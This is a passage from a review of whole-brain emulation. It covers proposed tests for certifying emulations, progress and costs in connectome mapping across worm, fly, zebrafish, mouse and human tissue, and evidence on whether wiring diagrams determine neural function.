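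The three properties conflict in practice. Electron microscopy can show synapses, but it can't track changes in a living brain. MRI can scan the whole brain repeatedly, but in far less detail. According to the review, a human twin would therefore combine electron microscopy of small regions, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and MRI of the individual. Such a twin could be medically useful, but most of its synapses would be estimates based on averages. It would lack the accurate connectome that a minimal brain emulation requires, and if memories depend on particular synapses, it would also lack most of the person's memories.

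Updating also matters less for an emulation than for a digital twin. A twin meant to guide a patient's treatment has to be updated as the patient changes. An emulation made by destructive scanning has no living original to track, and a good one should start to differ from the scanned brain as soon as it has experiences of its own.

The scale works best as an upper limit, because a model built on good measurements may still have the wrong update rules.

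### Tests that could certify a milestone

De Domenico, d'Andrea and colleagues (2026), in *A digital twin should make a risky claim*, argue that a digital twin should be a model that researchers can update, test against interventions and show to fail. The same standard suits emulation. The tests below are ordered roughly from weak to strong, but they measure different things, so passing a later one doesn't make the earlier ones unnecessary.

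**Held-out activity.** Researchers fit the model to part of a recording and check whether it predicts the rest. This catches a model that has only memorised its data, but is much worse at detecting wrong causes. If neuron A always fires just before neuron B, A may drive B, or an unrecorded neuron may drive both, with its signal reaching B slightly later. Models of either arrangement could predict new recordings equally well. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that, for reasons like this, passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters uniquely. The recordings also tend to last minutes or hours, so they give little information about slower changes.

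**Perturbation.** Silencing neuron A in the animal would show whether it drives neuron B. B should go quiet if A drives it, but keep firing if another neuron drives both. Researchers can do this with optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off, and then make the same change in the model to see whether it responds as the animal did. A model that reproduces the correlations but gets the causes wrong will usually fail such a test eventually.

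Perturbation tests can't cover every combination of neurons, and neurons may have effects together that they don't have singly. The worm's 302 neurons form 45,451 pairs, and a fly's 140,000 form about 9.8 billion. Researchers would have to test a sample, preferably chosen after the builders have finalized the model. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* extends the idea to disturbing the whole animal. A simulated worm should respond to a poke or a light as a real worm would, and it should keep behaving like a worm instead of accumulating errors over time.

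**Behaviour in a body.** The model's output moves a simulated or robotic body, the movement changes what the body senses, and these sensations become the model's next input. A small error that hardly affects a prediction of neural activity can make the body fall over, so this test reveals faults that the others miss.

It can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a simulation of human walking with 54 muscles and no neural network, which found its gait by minimising energy use. Body mechanics and optimisation can therefore produce convincing movement without a brain model. Similarly, if the builders adjust how motor neurons control muscles until the fly walks properly, its walking is weak evidence that the neurons are right. They should set the connection between brain and body from separate measurements and then keep it fixed. Failure can be ambiguous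 too, because new emulations may need time to learn to use unfamiliar bodies, as Sandberg and Bostrom expect.

**Behaviour in new situations.** Researchers test the model in conditions that weren't used to build it and compare its behaviour with that of real animals in the same conditions. A model that has only captured a fixed set of responses should do badly. Linssen and Koene compare two ways of forecasting the weather, from statistics of the previous days' temperature and rain or from a detailed simulation of the atmosphere. Both might forecast an ordinary day well, but Linssen and Koene would expect the simulation to cope better with conditions it hadn't been fitted to.

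Success in new situations is still indirect evidence about mechanism, because a model trained on sufficiently varied data may also generalise. No list of new situations is complete. A good generic model of the species could also pass without preserving anything specific to the scanned animal.

**Retention of learning.** The 2008 roadmap suggests training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation retains the trained response. A generic model should fail this test. In a careful version, researchers might train ten flies, each to avoid one of two odours chosen at random, and keep the choices secret from the people who build and test the emulations. The chance of guessing all ten correctly would be 1 in 1,024. Since the brains would be the builders' only source of information about the choices, a perfect result would be very strong evidence that the process captures at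 least some memories.

This would also test the accuracy of the scan. Linssen and Koene point out that manual proofreading of a larval fly connectome suggested the reconstruction had missed synapses. If synapses store memories, as many neuroscientists think, such omissions could erase or distort those memories. But a failed test wouldn't show whether missing synapses or some other fault caused the failure.

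A model with no plasticity might pass the retention test, because the training would already have changed the wiring it copied. So the invertebrate milestone also needs a test of new learning, in which researchers give the emulation and untrained flies the same training and compare how fast they learn and how long they remember.

The necessary tests depend on the milestone. For a partial emulation of a retina, predicting held-out activity and the effects of perturbations would probably be enough, since a retina has no behaviour of its own. A worm emulation should also move and respond like a worm when given a body. An insect emulation should pass all the tests, including those for new learning. For a human, the researchers would also need a record of the person's skills and memories from before the scan.

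### The lack of agreed standards

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the field has no standardised evaluation criteria. They want tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled perturbations, as well as activity prediction. The first standardised benchmarks, among them ZAPBench for larval zebrafish, measure how well a model predicts future neural activity. They allow fair comparison between models, which is progress, but activity prediction is the weakest of these three tests.

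Linssen and Koene propose a much broader battery of tests for humans, which would measure the dynamics of the underlying network and the emulated person's performance on a comprehensive range of skills. They define fidelity as how well the model's behaviour matches that of the original individual, or of typical brains, and they want legal and ethical standards to include a recommended minimum set of tests. They don't offer a single fidelity score, because they consider one hard to define and expect people to disagree about which losses are acceptable. For example, someone might accept a cheaper emulation that was slightly worse at mental arithmetic, but not one that had lost its childhood memories.

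Both authors belong to the Carboncopies foundation, which hosts a group working on an updated roadmap. The group plans to release sections as drafts for public comment. Those drafts would be a good place to set an explicit passing threshold for each milestone.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* estimates that "metrics and benchmarks for brain emulation models" would cost roughly $100,000 or more. It puts a continuous public competition on neuroscience datasets, a "Kaggle for Brain Emulation" named after a website that hosts data-science contests, at around $1 million or more. It puts an attempt at an insect-scale emulation at $100 million or more, about a thousand times the estimate for metrics and benchmarks.

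## How far has brain mapping come?

A minimal brain emulation requires an accurate connectome, and mapping is the best-documented part of the work. The first complete map, of the worm, took 16 years. Researchers have since mapped the central nervous system of the fruit fly in both sexes and imaged a cubic millimetre of cortex from both a mouse and a human. They have checked only a small part of the tracing in the two mammal samples, so the headline totals call for some caution.

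### From a brain to a wiring diagram

After fixing the brain, technicians stain it so that cell membranes show up under the microscope. For electron microscopy, they usually cut it into sections 30 to 40 nanometres thick. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2025) describes a machine that collects over 4,000 sections a day, each about one square millimetre. A day's sections make a stack only 0.16 millimetres thick, so one machine would need more than eight years to slice a mouse brain. If a section tears or goes missing, every fibre that ran through it has a gap.

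The team that mapped the male fly avoided handling such thin sections. According to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, the team cut the nervous system into 66 pieces, scanned the surface of each, shaved off a very thin layer and scanned again. Seven electron microscopes ran for a year.

Software then aligns the images into a volume made of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, and traces cells through it. One common program, the flood-filling network, starts from a point inside a cell and adds neighbouring voxels until it reaches the cell's edge. This produces many fragments, which another program has to join into neurons. Google's PATHFINDER generates possible ways to assemble the fragments and checks whether each resulting shape is plausible for a neuron.

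Tracing programs still make split errors, which break one neuron into pieces and lose real connections, and merge errors, which join two neurons and create false connections. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* explains that proofreaders correct these errors by removing branches that belong to other cells and reattaching missing ones. A single merge near a cell body can wrongly assign a neuron thousands of its neighbour's synapses.

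No team checks every fragment. *Autoproof* (2025), a paper on automating some of this work, says current reconstructions are too large for teams to ensure that everything in them is correct. Teams instead aim for a certain level of completeness, often measured by the share of connectivity in well-reconstructed neurons. Even a finished map therefore contains some loose fragments.

Software also has to find the synapses in electron microscope images, using structural features such as the dense patch of protein on the receiving side. It then assigns each synapse to a sending and a receiving cell. If the tracing is wrong, even a correctly detected synapse will link the wrong neurons.

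### Expanding the tissue

A conventional light microscope can't separate features closer than 200 to 300 nanometres, which is far too coarse to distinguish tightly packed axons. Expansion microscopy solves this by enlarging the tissue. In *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) used an expansion method called LICONN to trace all the neurons in a block of mouse brain.

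Researchers perfuse a mouse with a fixative containing an ingredient of a gel that swells in water. They then slice the brain and chemically anchor its proteins to the gel. Heat and chemicals loosen the tissue so that it can expand with the gel to about four times its original width. At this stage, the researchers can mark chosen proteins with antibodies. They then add a second gel to stop the sample shrinking and a third to expand it further, to about 16 times its original width. Finally, a dye that binds to proteins generally makes all the cells visible. The microscope resolves about 280 nanometres across and 730 in depth, which, after dividing by the 16-fold expansion, corresponds to roughly 20 and 50 nanometres in the original tissue.

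To test whether people could follow neurons in these images, Tavakoli and colleagues gave two tracers 37 stretches of axon, totalling 880 micrometres, and hid the fluorescent label that marked the correct path. The tracers' consensus tracing contained one error, or 1.1 per millimetre. At that rate, tracing a one-centimetre axon would produce about 11 errors, though a rate based on a single error is imprecise. In a separate test, the tracers found 259 of 289 dendritic spines, or 90 percent.

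The strongest argument for expansion microscopy is that LICONN can show particular synaptic proteins in the same tissue as the wiring, whereas electron microscopy needs a second imaging method to do so. Those proteins may help to determine functional parameters that the wiring alone does not.

Speed is a weaker argument for LICONN than people often suggest. LICONN took 6.5 hours to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and Collins and colleagues calculate that a whole cubic millimetre would take 9.4 months on one microscope. That is about as fast as the electron microscope that imaged the human sample.

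| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | Voxels of 4 × 4 × 33 to 40 nm | About 20 nm across and 50 nm in depth (LICONN) |
| Largest densely traced block of mammalian cortex | About 1 mm³ | About 0.001 mm³ |
| Demonstrated speed per microscope | 0.03 to 0.1 mm³ a month | About 0.1 mm³ a month (LICONN) |
| Projected speed per microscope | 0.3 mm³ a month | About 9 mm³ of original tissue a month |
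| Cost per microscope | $250,000 to $4 million | $104,000 to $300,000 for fast light-sheet models |
| Molecules | Very few directly | Chosen proteins, alongside the wiring |

Collins and colleagues base their projected speed for expansion on a combination they call hypothetical. It starts from an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who expanded a mouse olfactory bulb twofold and imaged it in ten days with a light-sheet microscope, which illuminates one thin plane of tissue at a time. The images were detailed enough to reconstruct axons but not some dendrites and synapses. Collins and colleagues assume that 4.5-fold expansion would fix this, and they allow for the extra volume. They also assume that someone will find a good way to section expanded tissue, which nobody had done when they wrote.

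### Barcodes for neurons

E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make tracing easier by giving neurons different molecular labels. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) explains its method, PRISM. Genetic techniques make each neuron produce a random combination of protein tags, and antibodies make the tags visible under a light microscope. If two fragments on either side of a gap have the same combination, they probably belong to the same cell, so a program can join them without following the fibre all the way.

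The pilot study, in mouse hippocampus, used 18 tags. Each can be present or absent, which gives 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so on average about 270 would share each combination. This may not matter much, because a tracing program mainly has to distinguish fragments that lie close together. Giving every neuron in a mouse brain a unique label would be much harder. If all combinations were equally likely, E11 Bio would need about 52 tags for a better-than-even chance of doing so.

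Researchers disagree about how detailed the images still need to be. Payne says future microscopes such as ExA-SPIM, a very fast light-sheet instrument from the Allen Institute, will be essential for mapping large volumes. Collins and colleagues, one of whom works at E11 Bio, leave ExA-SPIM out of their comparison because, even with 24-fold expansion, its voxels would measure about 42 × 42 × 104 nanometres, which they consider probably too coarse. Barcodes might make coarser images good enough, but Collins and colleagues found little quantitative evidence of how much coarser the images could be.

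### The record by organism

The table gives the main maps so far. The synapse and connection counts are not strictly comparable, because projects detect and filter synapses differently.

| Organism | Date | Extent | State of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 1986 | 302 neurons, pieced together from several animals | Traced by hand |
| Adult fly, half a female brain | 2020 | 25,000 neurons, 21 million connections | Proofread |
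| Adult fly, female brain (FlyWire) | 2024 | About 140,000 neurons | Proofread |
| Adult fly, female brain and nerve cord | June 2026 | About 160,000 neurons | Published as complete |
| Adult fly, male brain and nerve cord | Preprint 2025, journal September 2026 | 166,691 neurons, 125 million connections | Fully proofread |
| Larval zebrafish | Ongoing | Whole brain, about 100,000 neurons | Traced by software, proofreading under way |
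| Mouse cortex (MICrONS) | 2025 | 1 mm³, about 120,000 neurons, 523 million synapses | A small fraction of neurons proofread |
| Human cortex | 2024 | About 1 mm³, about 16,000 neurons | 104 neurons proofread |

The worm is the only animal with a sizeable collection of maps. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete datasets, which cover both sexes and five stages of development. Researchers also finished mapping a fruit fly larva's brain in 2023.

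Maps of the adult fly now include the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a circuit from the eyes to the legs. Harvard Medical School and Princeton led work on the female map, according to Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026). *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), the preprint of the male map, sorts the neurons into 11,691 types. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call the published version the largest brain map to date by number of neurons.

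The zebrafish may soon be more useful for emulation than its size suggests. Januszewski and Jain describe a preliminary dataset that records neural activity and structure in the same larva. Such paired data is rare, and it lets researchers compare a neuron's activity with its connections. As of September 2026, the fully proofread zebrafish map was not yet available.

The MICrONS mouse map has roughly four times as many synapses as the male fly map has connections, but its tracing is much less reliable overall. Proofreaders had made 1,046,656 edits by September 2024. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the project's main paper, says that completeness varies from cell to cell because different teams corrected the neurons they needed for their own studies. Anyone using the mouse map therefore has to know which neurons were corrected.

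Zanichelli and colleagues give the human sample's share of a human brain as 0.00007 percent in one place and 0.000001 percent in another. The smaller figure must be a mistake, because one cubic millimetre out of 1.2 million is about 0.00008 percent. The mouse sample is about 0.2 percent of a mouse brain.

Current mouse projects aim to map about 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 percent of the brain. New funding is also going into equipment that other laboratories could use. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a project led by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome.

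### Which number measures progress?

Volume is the easiest measure to report and the one that most favors mammal projects. The human sample has about 57 times the volume of an entire adult fly brain by Collins and colleagues' figure for the fly, or 25 times by Zanichelli and colleagues' larger figure, but proofreaders have finished fewer than 1 percent of the sample's neurons. Counting only proofread neurons corrects for this and puts the male fly first, but it ignores neuron size, and a mouse neuron takes much more work than a fly's.

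The cost of mapping each neuron has fallen about 165-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it was $16,500 for the original worm map, in 2025 dollars, and about $100 for recent larval zebrafish work. Multiplying by the number of neurons gives about $5 million for the worm and $10 million for the fish, so the total is twice as high for the fish because it has far more neurons.

The zebrafish price per neuron is too low for mammals, whose brains have more tissue to image and trace for each neuron. A mouse brain has about eight times as much tissue per neuron as a larval zebrafish brain, and a human brain about 17 times as much. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons puts the cost for mice at over $1,000 per neuron, which would make a whole mouse brain cost more than $70 billion.

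Error rate is the best measure of whether a map is right, but teams report it in ways that are hard to compare. Tavakoli and colleagues give errors per millimetre for human tracers. PATHFINDER reportedly made a tenth as many errors on axons in mouse cortex as the previous best method. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) reports that adding artificial neuron shapes to the training data reduced errors by a further 4.4 percent. These are real improvements, but relative reductions don't show how many errors remain. For an emulation, the useful figures would be the share of connections that are wrong or missing after proofreading and the hours of human work needed to reach that accuracy.

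### What would a mouse brain cost?

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. According to Schons's summary, imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, cost $200 to $300 million, and produce about 500 petabytes of images. Proofreading would cost another $7 to $21 billion. The whole project could take up to 17 years.

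Payne's breakdown of the same estimate adds $800 million for aligning and tracing the images. He says proofreading accounts for more than 95 percent of the total, but his figures give 86 to 95 percent. Either way, cheaper microscopes would hardly change the total price unless proofreading also became much cheaper.

Schons now thinks that researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or roughly $1.40 per neuron. He says this is possible because expansion allows cheaper light microscopes to replace electron microscopes, barcodes make neurons easier to trace, and PATHFINDER greatly reduces the checking. Payne is more cautious about cost. He forecasts a mouse map within five years of December 2024 at a hundredth of the earlier cost, which would be $80 to $220 million on his breakdown. He expects later maps to be cheaper, once the development and the microscopes are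 paid for.

Schons gives PATHFINDER's proofreading speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that speed, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres, the size Collins and colleagues use, would take 7.4 million hours to proofread, or about 3,700 working years of 2,000 hours each. Januszewski and Rieger say that their 4.4 percent improvement would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain, which implies a total of about 3,570. The two totals are close, which suggests that Schons's figure refers to hours of human work. But they aren't independent, because both depend on Google's own measurements.

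This is a huge improvement on the Wellcome estimate but not enough to make $100 million a realistic budget. Spending all of it on 7.4 million hours of proofreading would pay about $13 an hour and leave nothing for microscopes, computers or sample preparation. Barcodes or better software would have to remove most of the remaining proofreading.

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* reports that 29 experts proofread the male fly's nervous system over three years, an estimated 44 person-years of work. That is about half an hour per neuron. The mouse calculation allows only six minutes per neuron, though each mouse neuron takes up far more tissue. At the fly team's rate, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 18,500 person-years. Newer software should be faster, but no project has yet shown a fivefold reduction on a whole brain.

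The three advances were also demonstrated separately. PATHFINDER's reported results are for electron microscope images, while barcodes require light microscopy. LICONN's largest block was about two millionths of a mouse brain. A full-scale project would have to put barcodes into neurons throughout the brain, expand and section the tissue without losing fibres, and match the fibres across the cuts. Payne acknowledges that E11 Bio still has to show that PRISM works on large volumes, and he expects some proofreading to remain.

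Januszewski, who worked on both LICONN and PATHFINDER, wrote with Rieger in April 2026 that reconstructing entire mammal brains "remains far out of reach". They weren't assessing Schons's budget, but their view is a good reason to treat his $100 million figure as a target rather than a price. The 10-cubic-millimetre projects could test his figure, which implies that a volume of that size should cost about $2 million, excluding the initial cost of developing the methods and buying equipment.

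### From a mouse to a human

By Collins and colleagues' figures, a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but about 2,400 times the volume. Imaging and storage grow with volume, and so does proofreading if the number of errors per cubic millimetre stays the same.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging with $100 million of the fastest electron microscopes | 0.7 years | 1,667 years |
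| Imaging with $100 million of light-sheet microscopes (hypothetical) | 5 days | 34 years |
| Raw images at 18 nm voxels | 86 petabytes | 206 exabytes |
| Raw images at 10 nm voxels | About 1 exabyte | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes |
| Proofreading at 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour | 7.4 million hours | 18 billion hours |

The electron microscope times assume that 200 machines run without stopping. The engineers who built this type expected them to run 65 percent of the time, which raises the estimates to about one year for a mouse and 2,400 years for a human. Microscopes work in parallel, so buying more would shorten this, but even $10 billion worth would need about 24 years for a human brain. The light-sheet estimate is much shorter, if the hypothetical combination works. Some expansion methods would make preparation awkward, because a human brain expanded 24-fold would be more than 3.5 metres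 long.

An exabyte is a million terabytes, and a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes. At the 2023 hard disk price that Collins and colleagues use, $11 per terabyte, storing an exabyte would cost about $11 million, and storing the images of a human brain would cost $22 to $31 billion. Payne puts cloud storage for a single mouse brain at over $1 billion, so he wants to process images as they arrive instead of keeping them all. One compression method has shrunk electron microscope images by up to 128 times without making the tracing significantly worse. At that ratio, the disks for a human brain would cost $170 to $240 million.

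Proofreading is the hardest part to scale. Eighteen billion hours of proofreading is about nine million working years, so 100,000 full-time proofreaders would need 90 years. Developers would have to reduce the proofreading needed per cubic millimetre another 2,400-fold to map a human brain with no more human labour than the current estimate for a mouse brain.

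## What must be known beyond the wiring, and can it be measured?

Even a perfect connectome would not be enough to run a brain. It would show that neuron A connects to neuron B, but it would not reliably show how strongly A affects B, whether A excites or inhibits B, how easily B fires, or how any of this changes with experience. A modeller has to get these functional parameters and update rules from somewhere else. The number needed depends on the emulation's level of detail.

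### The eleven levels

Sandberg and Bostrom use a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one that John Fiala introduced at the 2007 workshop. From level 4 to level 10, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds more.

| Level | Name | What the model tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level representations of information, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Functional areas and the links between them |
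| 3 | Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages across the cell membrane |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites in each part of a cell |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
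| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins have assembled |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where the complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The position of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

The workshop's informal poll favoured levels 4 to 6. Fiala thought an emulation would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one brain, and probably level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels, chemical messengers and random synaptic release contribute to the brain's computations. Others put the minimum for an individual brain at level 5. These were the intuitions of a small group of experts, and no experiment had settled the matter.

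Coarse models take little computing power to run but require a great deal of understanding. A level 1 emulation would require a theory of how people think. Fine models need less theory but far more data and computing power, and at level 11 quantum physics may prevent anyone from scanning the brain accurately enough. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the first emulations may have to use a finer level than later ones, because their builders won't yet know what they can safely leave out.

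Emulation is feasible only if the brain has scale separation at some usable level, meaning that a model can reproduce the dynamics at that level without simulating finer detail. This separation might occur at the synapse, where a simple formula for the effect on signals could replace the detailed chemistry. It might also occur between individual molecules and concentrations, in which case a model could track only the concentrations.

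There is some reason to think an emulation can ignore detail below a certain level. Molecules in a living cell collide constantly and at random, so an animal whose behaviour depended on the exact position of each one could hardly do the same thing twice. An emulation could replace this randomness with random numbers that have the same statistics. But brains amplify some small events, such as the stimulation of a single neuron, so we can't infer from the randomness alone how coarse a model can be.

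### What would show that no level works?

Researchers could test a proposed level. Suppose they think level 5 is enough for a fish's swimming circuit. They give the fish a drug that alters one protein, measure the circuit's voltages, currents and ion channels again, and put the new values into the model. If the model still predicts what the circuit does, the protein matters only through properties the model already tracks. If the circuit changes in a way the model doesn't predict, level 5 leaves out something important.

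If models failed to reproduce changes like this at every level of detail that anyone could scan and compute, no level would work, because finer causes would keep affecting the brain in ways the models could not capture. This would be hard to prove, and the evidence would more likely be a long series of models in which each added level of detail improved the predictions slightly but none brought them within the animal's own variability.

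The right level may also depend on how long the model has to run. Lasting memories depend on cells making new proteins, and proteins first appear at level 7, outside the range that most workshop participants favoured. A level 4 or 5 model could still form lasting memories if a simple rule captured what the proteins do to each synapse. If no such rule exists, scale separation could hold over a second of behaviour but fail over a month of learning, and a one-second test would not reveal the problem.

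### Different circuits with the same rhythm

The classic evidence that wiring alone doesn't determine activity comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons among the nerves of a crustacean's stomach. It produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified version of this circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. They tried five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, from zero to strong enough to override the receiving neuron's own activity. Combining these in every possible way gave 20,250,000 circuits.

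About four million of these, or 20 percent, fired in the right order. The team then compared them with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of each burst. A group of 452,516 circuits, 2.2 percent of the total, fell within the lobsters' normal range on every measure. These circuits had little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from the weakest to the strongest. Only the synapse from the second type of neuron in the sequence to the third was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters. When the team selected circuits whose rhythms agreed to within 10 percent on every measure, most synapses still varied over the whole range.

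Later models of the same kind of circuit behave similarly. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes one set in which all the circuits produced the same type of rhythm, although seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94 percent of their allowed range.

The opposite case is a greater concern for predicting activity from a connectome. Prinz and colleagues also found circuits with identical synaptic strengths that behaved very differently because their neurons had different internal properties. In some, one or two neurons fell silent, while in others the bursts were irregular or came in the wrong order. So even a connectome that gave the exact strength of every synapse would not be enough to predict the rhythm. The title of a 2025 study of 100 such models, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic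 than intrinsic conductances*, suggests a similar conclusion. If that finding holds in other circuits, modellers will need to know a neuron's excitability more accurately than the strength of its synapses, but excitability is the property that a wiring map shows least well.

These results are partly encouraging for emulation, because if many combinations of parameters work, a model doesn't need exactly the right one. But the values have to suit one another. In this experiment, about 98% of randomly chosen combinations would have failed, even though the circuit had only three neurons. A circuit can also produce the right output with the wrong parameters, which may hide the error. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls such hidden differences "cryptic" and notes that perturbations can reveal them.

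Prinz and colleagues describe their models as only semi-realistic. They add that a real lobster's circuit has to keep working when neuromodulators change its properties, which might rule out many of the 452,516 solutions.

### Following signals through a worm

The worm offers a more direct test, because its wiring has been public since 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022) bred worms whose neurons carried both a light-sensitive switch and a fluorescent indicator of activity. They held each worm still for up to 40 minutes and, every 30 seconds, activated one neuron with a brief pulse of light while imaging the rest of the head to see which other neurons responded.

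The team combined results from 113 worms to measure 23,427 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head. (Zanichelli and colleagues give 23,433, from the version published in 2023.) In 1,314 pairs, or 6 percent, the team was confident that a signal had passed from one neuron to the other. The test was deliberately strict, and for most pairs the team could not confidently say whether the neurons were connected.

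Randi and colleagues then built a model from the connectome and simulated the same experiment. They took the strength of each connection from anatomy and used gene expression to estimate whether it excited or inhibited its target. The model's predictions scored below 0 on R², a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for predictions no better than assuming the average response every time.

The obvious explanation is that the anatomy gave the wrong strengths and signs. For example, the sensory neuron AFD has the molecular equipment to inhibit its partner AIY, but measurements show that AFD excites AIY. So the team fitted the model's strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding connections that weren't in the connectome. The agreement improved but was still poor.

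Some of the missing signals travel outside the wiring. Neurons can release neuropeptides that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells with matching receptors. To look for these signals, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally. In 53 pairs of neurons, the signal was clear in ordinary worms and reliably absent in the mutants. Some of these signals arrived within seconds, much faster than many neuroscientists expect of neuropeptides. The 53 pairs are a minimum, because the method only counts pairs that lose their signal completely.

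The wiring still carried useful information. Neurons joined by a synapse were more likely to influence each other than neurons several steps apart, and pairs that the anatomical model predicted to be connected tended to respond more strongly. Some of the poor agreement may also come from the model's standard assumptions about how fast the worm's neurons react. But the measured signals predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did, which is hard to explain if the connectome contains everything a model needs.

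### How many recordings would settle it?

If many different models fit the same wiring, recordings of neural activity might narrow them down. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar studied this with simulated networks in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2024). One network, the teacher, stands for a real brain. A second, the student, has the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties, because a connectome doesn't reveal these. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar trained the student to reproduce the teacher's activity and checked whether the two networks behaved alike throughout.

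The wiring was often not enough, because a student could match the teacher on a task while its neurons behaved quite differently. But when the training included recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the student's other neurons also came to match the teacher's. The theory can also identify which neurons would be most useful to record.

A few neurons can reveal so much because knowing the wiring greatly reduces the number of unknowns. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons, each with two unknown properties, such as its excitability and how strongly it responds. That makes 2,000 unknowns if the wiring is known, but without it there could also be a million connection strengths to find. Recording 100 independent readings from each of 20 neurons would yield 2,000 numbers, in principle enough to solve for the 2,000 unknowns. Real readings are noisy and partly redundant, so more neurons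 would be needed, but they could still be a small fraction of the network.

This is the most encouraging theoretical result for emulation, since nobody can record every neuron in a mammal. But it rests on the favourable assumption that the student has the teacher's exact wiring and that only properties of neurons and synapses are unknown. In the worm, some signals pass between neurons that no synapse connects. A student without those routes might fit the recorded neurons by distorting its other parameters, and then predict the unrecorded ones wrongly.

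### What cell types can supply

The strongest evidence that researchers can infer function from structure comes from the fly's visual system. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled its motion pathways in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024). They started with the measured wiring of 64 cell types and tuned the unknown properties of the neurons and synapses until the network could detect motion. The model predicted the neurons' activity even though it wasn't fitted to recordings of them. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* (2026) reviews the evidence and reports that such models predict responses across dozens of experimental conditions.

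This doesn't contradict the results from lobsters and worms, because the fly modellers used more than the wiring. They knew what the circuit was for, and they assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties. That assumption greatly reduces the number of unknowns. The male fly connectome has about 14 neurons per type on average, and parts of the visual system repeat the same types hundreds of times. If researchers can measure one neuron of a type properly, they may not have to measure the others.

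Knowledge of a circuit's purpose is harder to transfer. A programmer can train a network to detect motion because the task is well defined, but nobody can write down the task of a patch of human frontal cortex in the same way.

There is some evidence from mammals too. Ding, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2024), in *Cell type-specific connectome predicts distributed working memory activity in the mouse brain*, used a large-scale model to link wiring and cell types to the activity that holds a memory for a short time. The model used much coarser wiring than an emulation would, since nobody has mapped all the synapses of a mouse brain. The result supports the idea that cell types matter, but it provides little evidence about whether an individual neuron's properties can be inferred from its type.

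Knowing each neuron's cell type could be enough to emulate a generic member of a species but not a particular individual. If two neurons of the same type differ because only one has taken part in learning, giving both the average value for their type erases that difference. Some of what a person knows might be stored in such differences, though much of it may be in the wiring and the size of synapses, which a scan can show.

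### Rules for fast and slow change

Building a model also requires knowing how neurons and synapses change. These changes happen on very different timescales, and the slower ones are generally harder to study.

| Timescale | What changes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages and spikes | The equations are well established, but each cell needs its own values |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | Synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use | Varies between types of synapse |
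| Minutes to hours | Long-term strengthening and weakening of synapses | Most rules come from artificial stimulation in the laboratory |
| Hours to days | New proteins stabilise some changes, and sleep affects which ones last | Depends on chemistry that electrical recordings don't show |
| Days to weeks | Neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones | Researchers must follow the same tissue for weeks |

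Synaptic-resolution scanning reveals little about the slower changes because it kills the animal. It shows the state of each synapse at one moment, not how the synapse would have changed by the next day. Live recordings are too short to capture these changes. Zanichelli and colleagues find that, for every organism they cover, the longest recordings last less than a hundredth of the animal's life. A typical worm lives about two weeks and can be imaged for a few hours in total.

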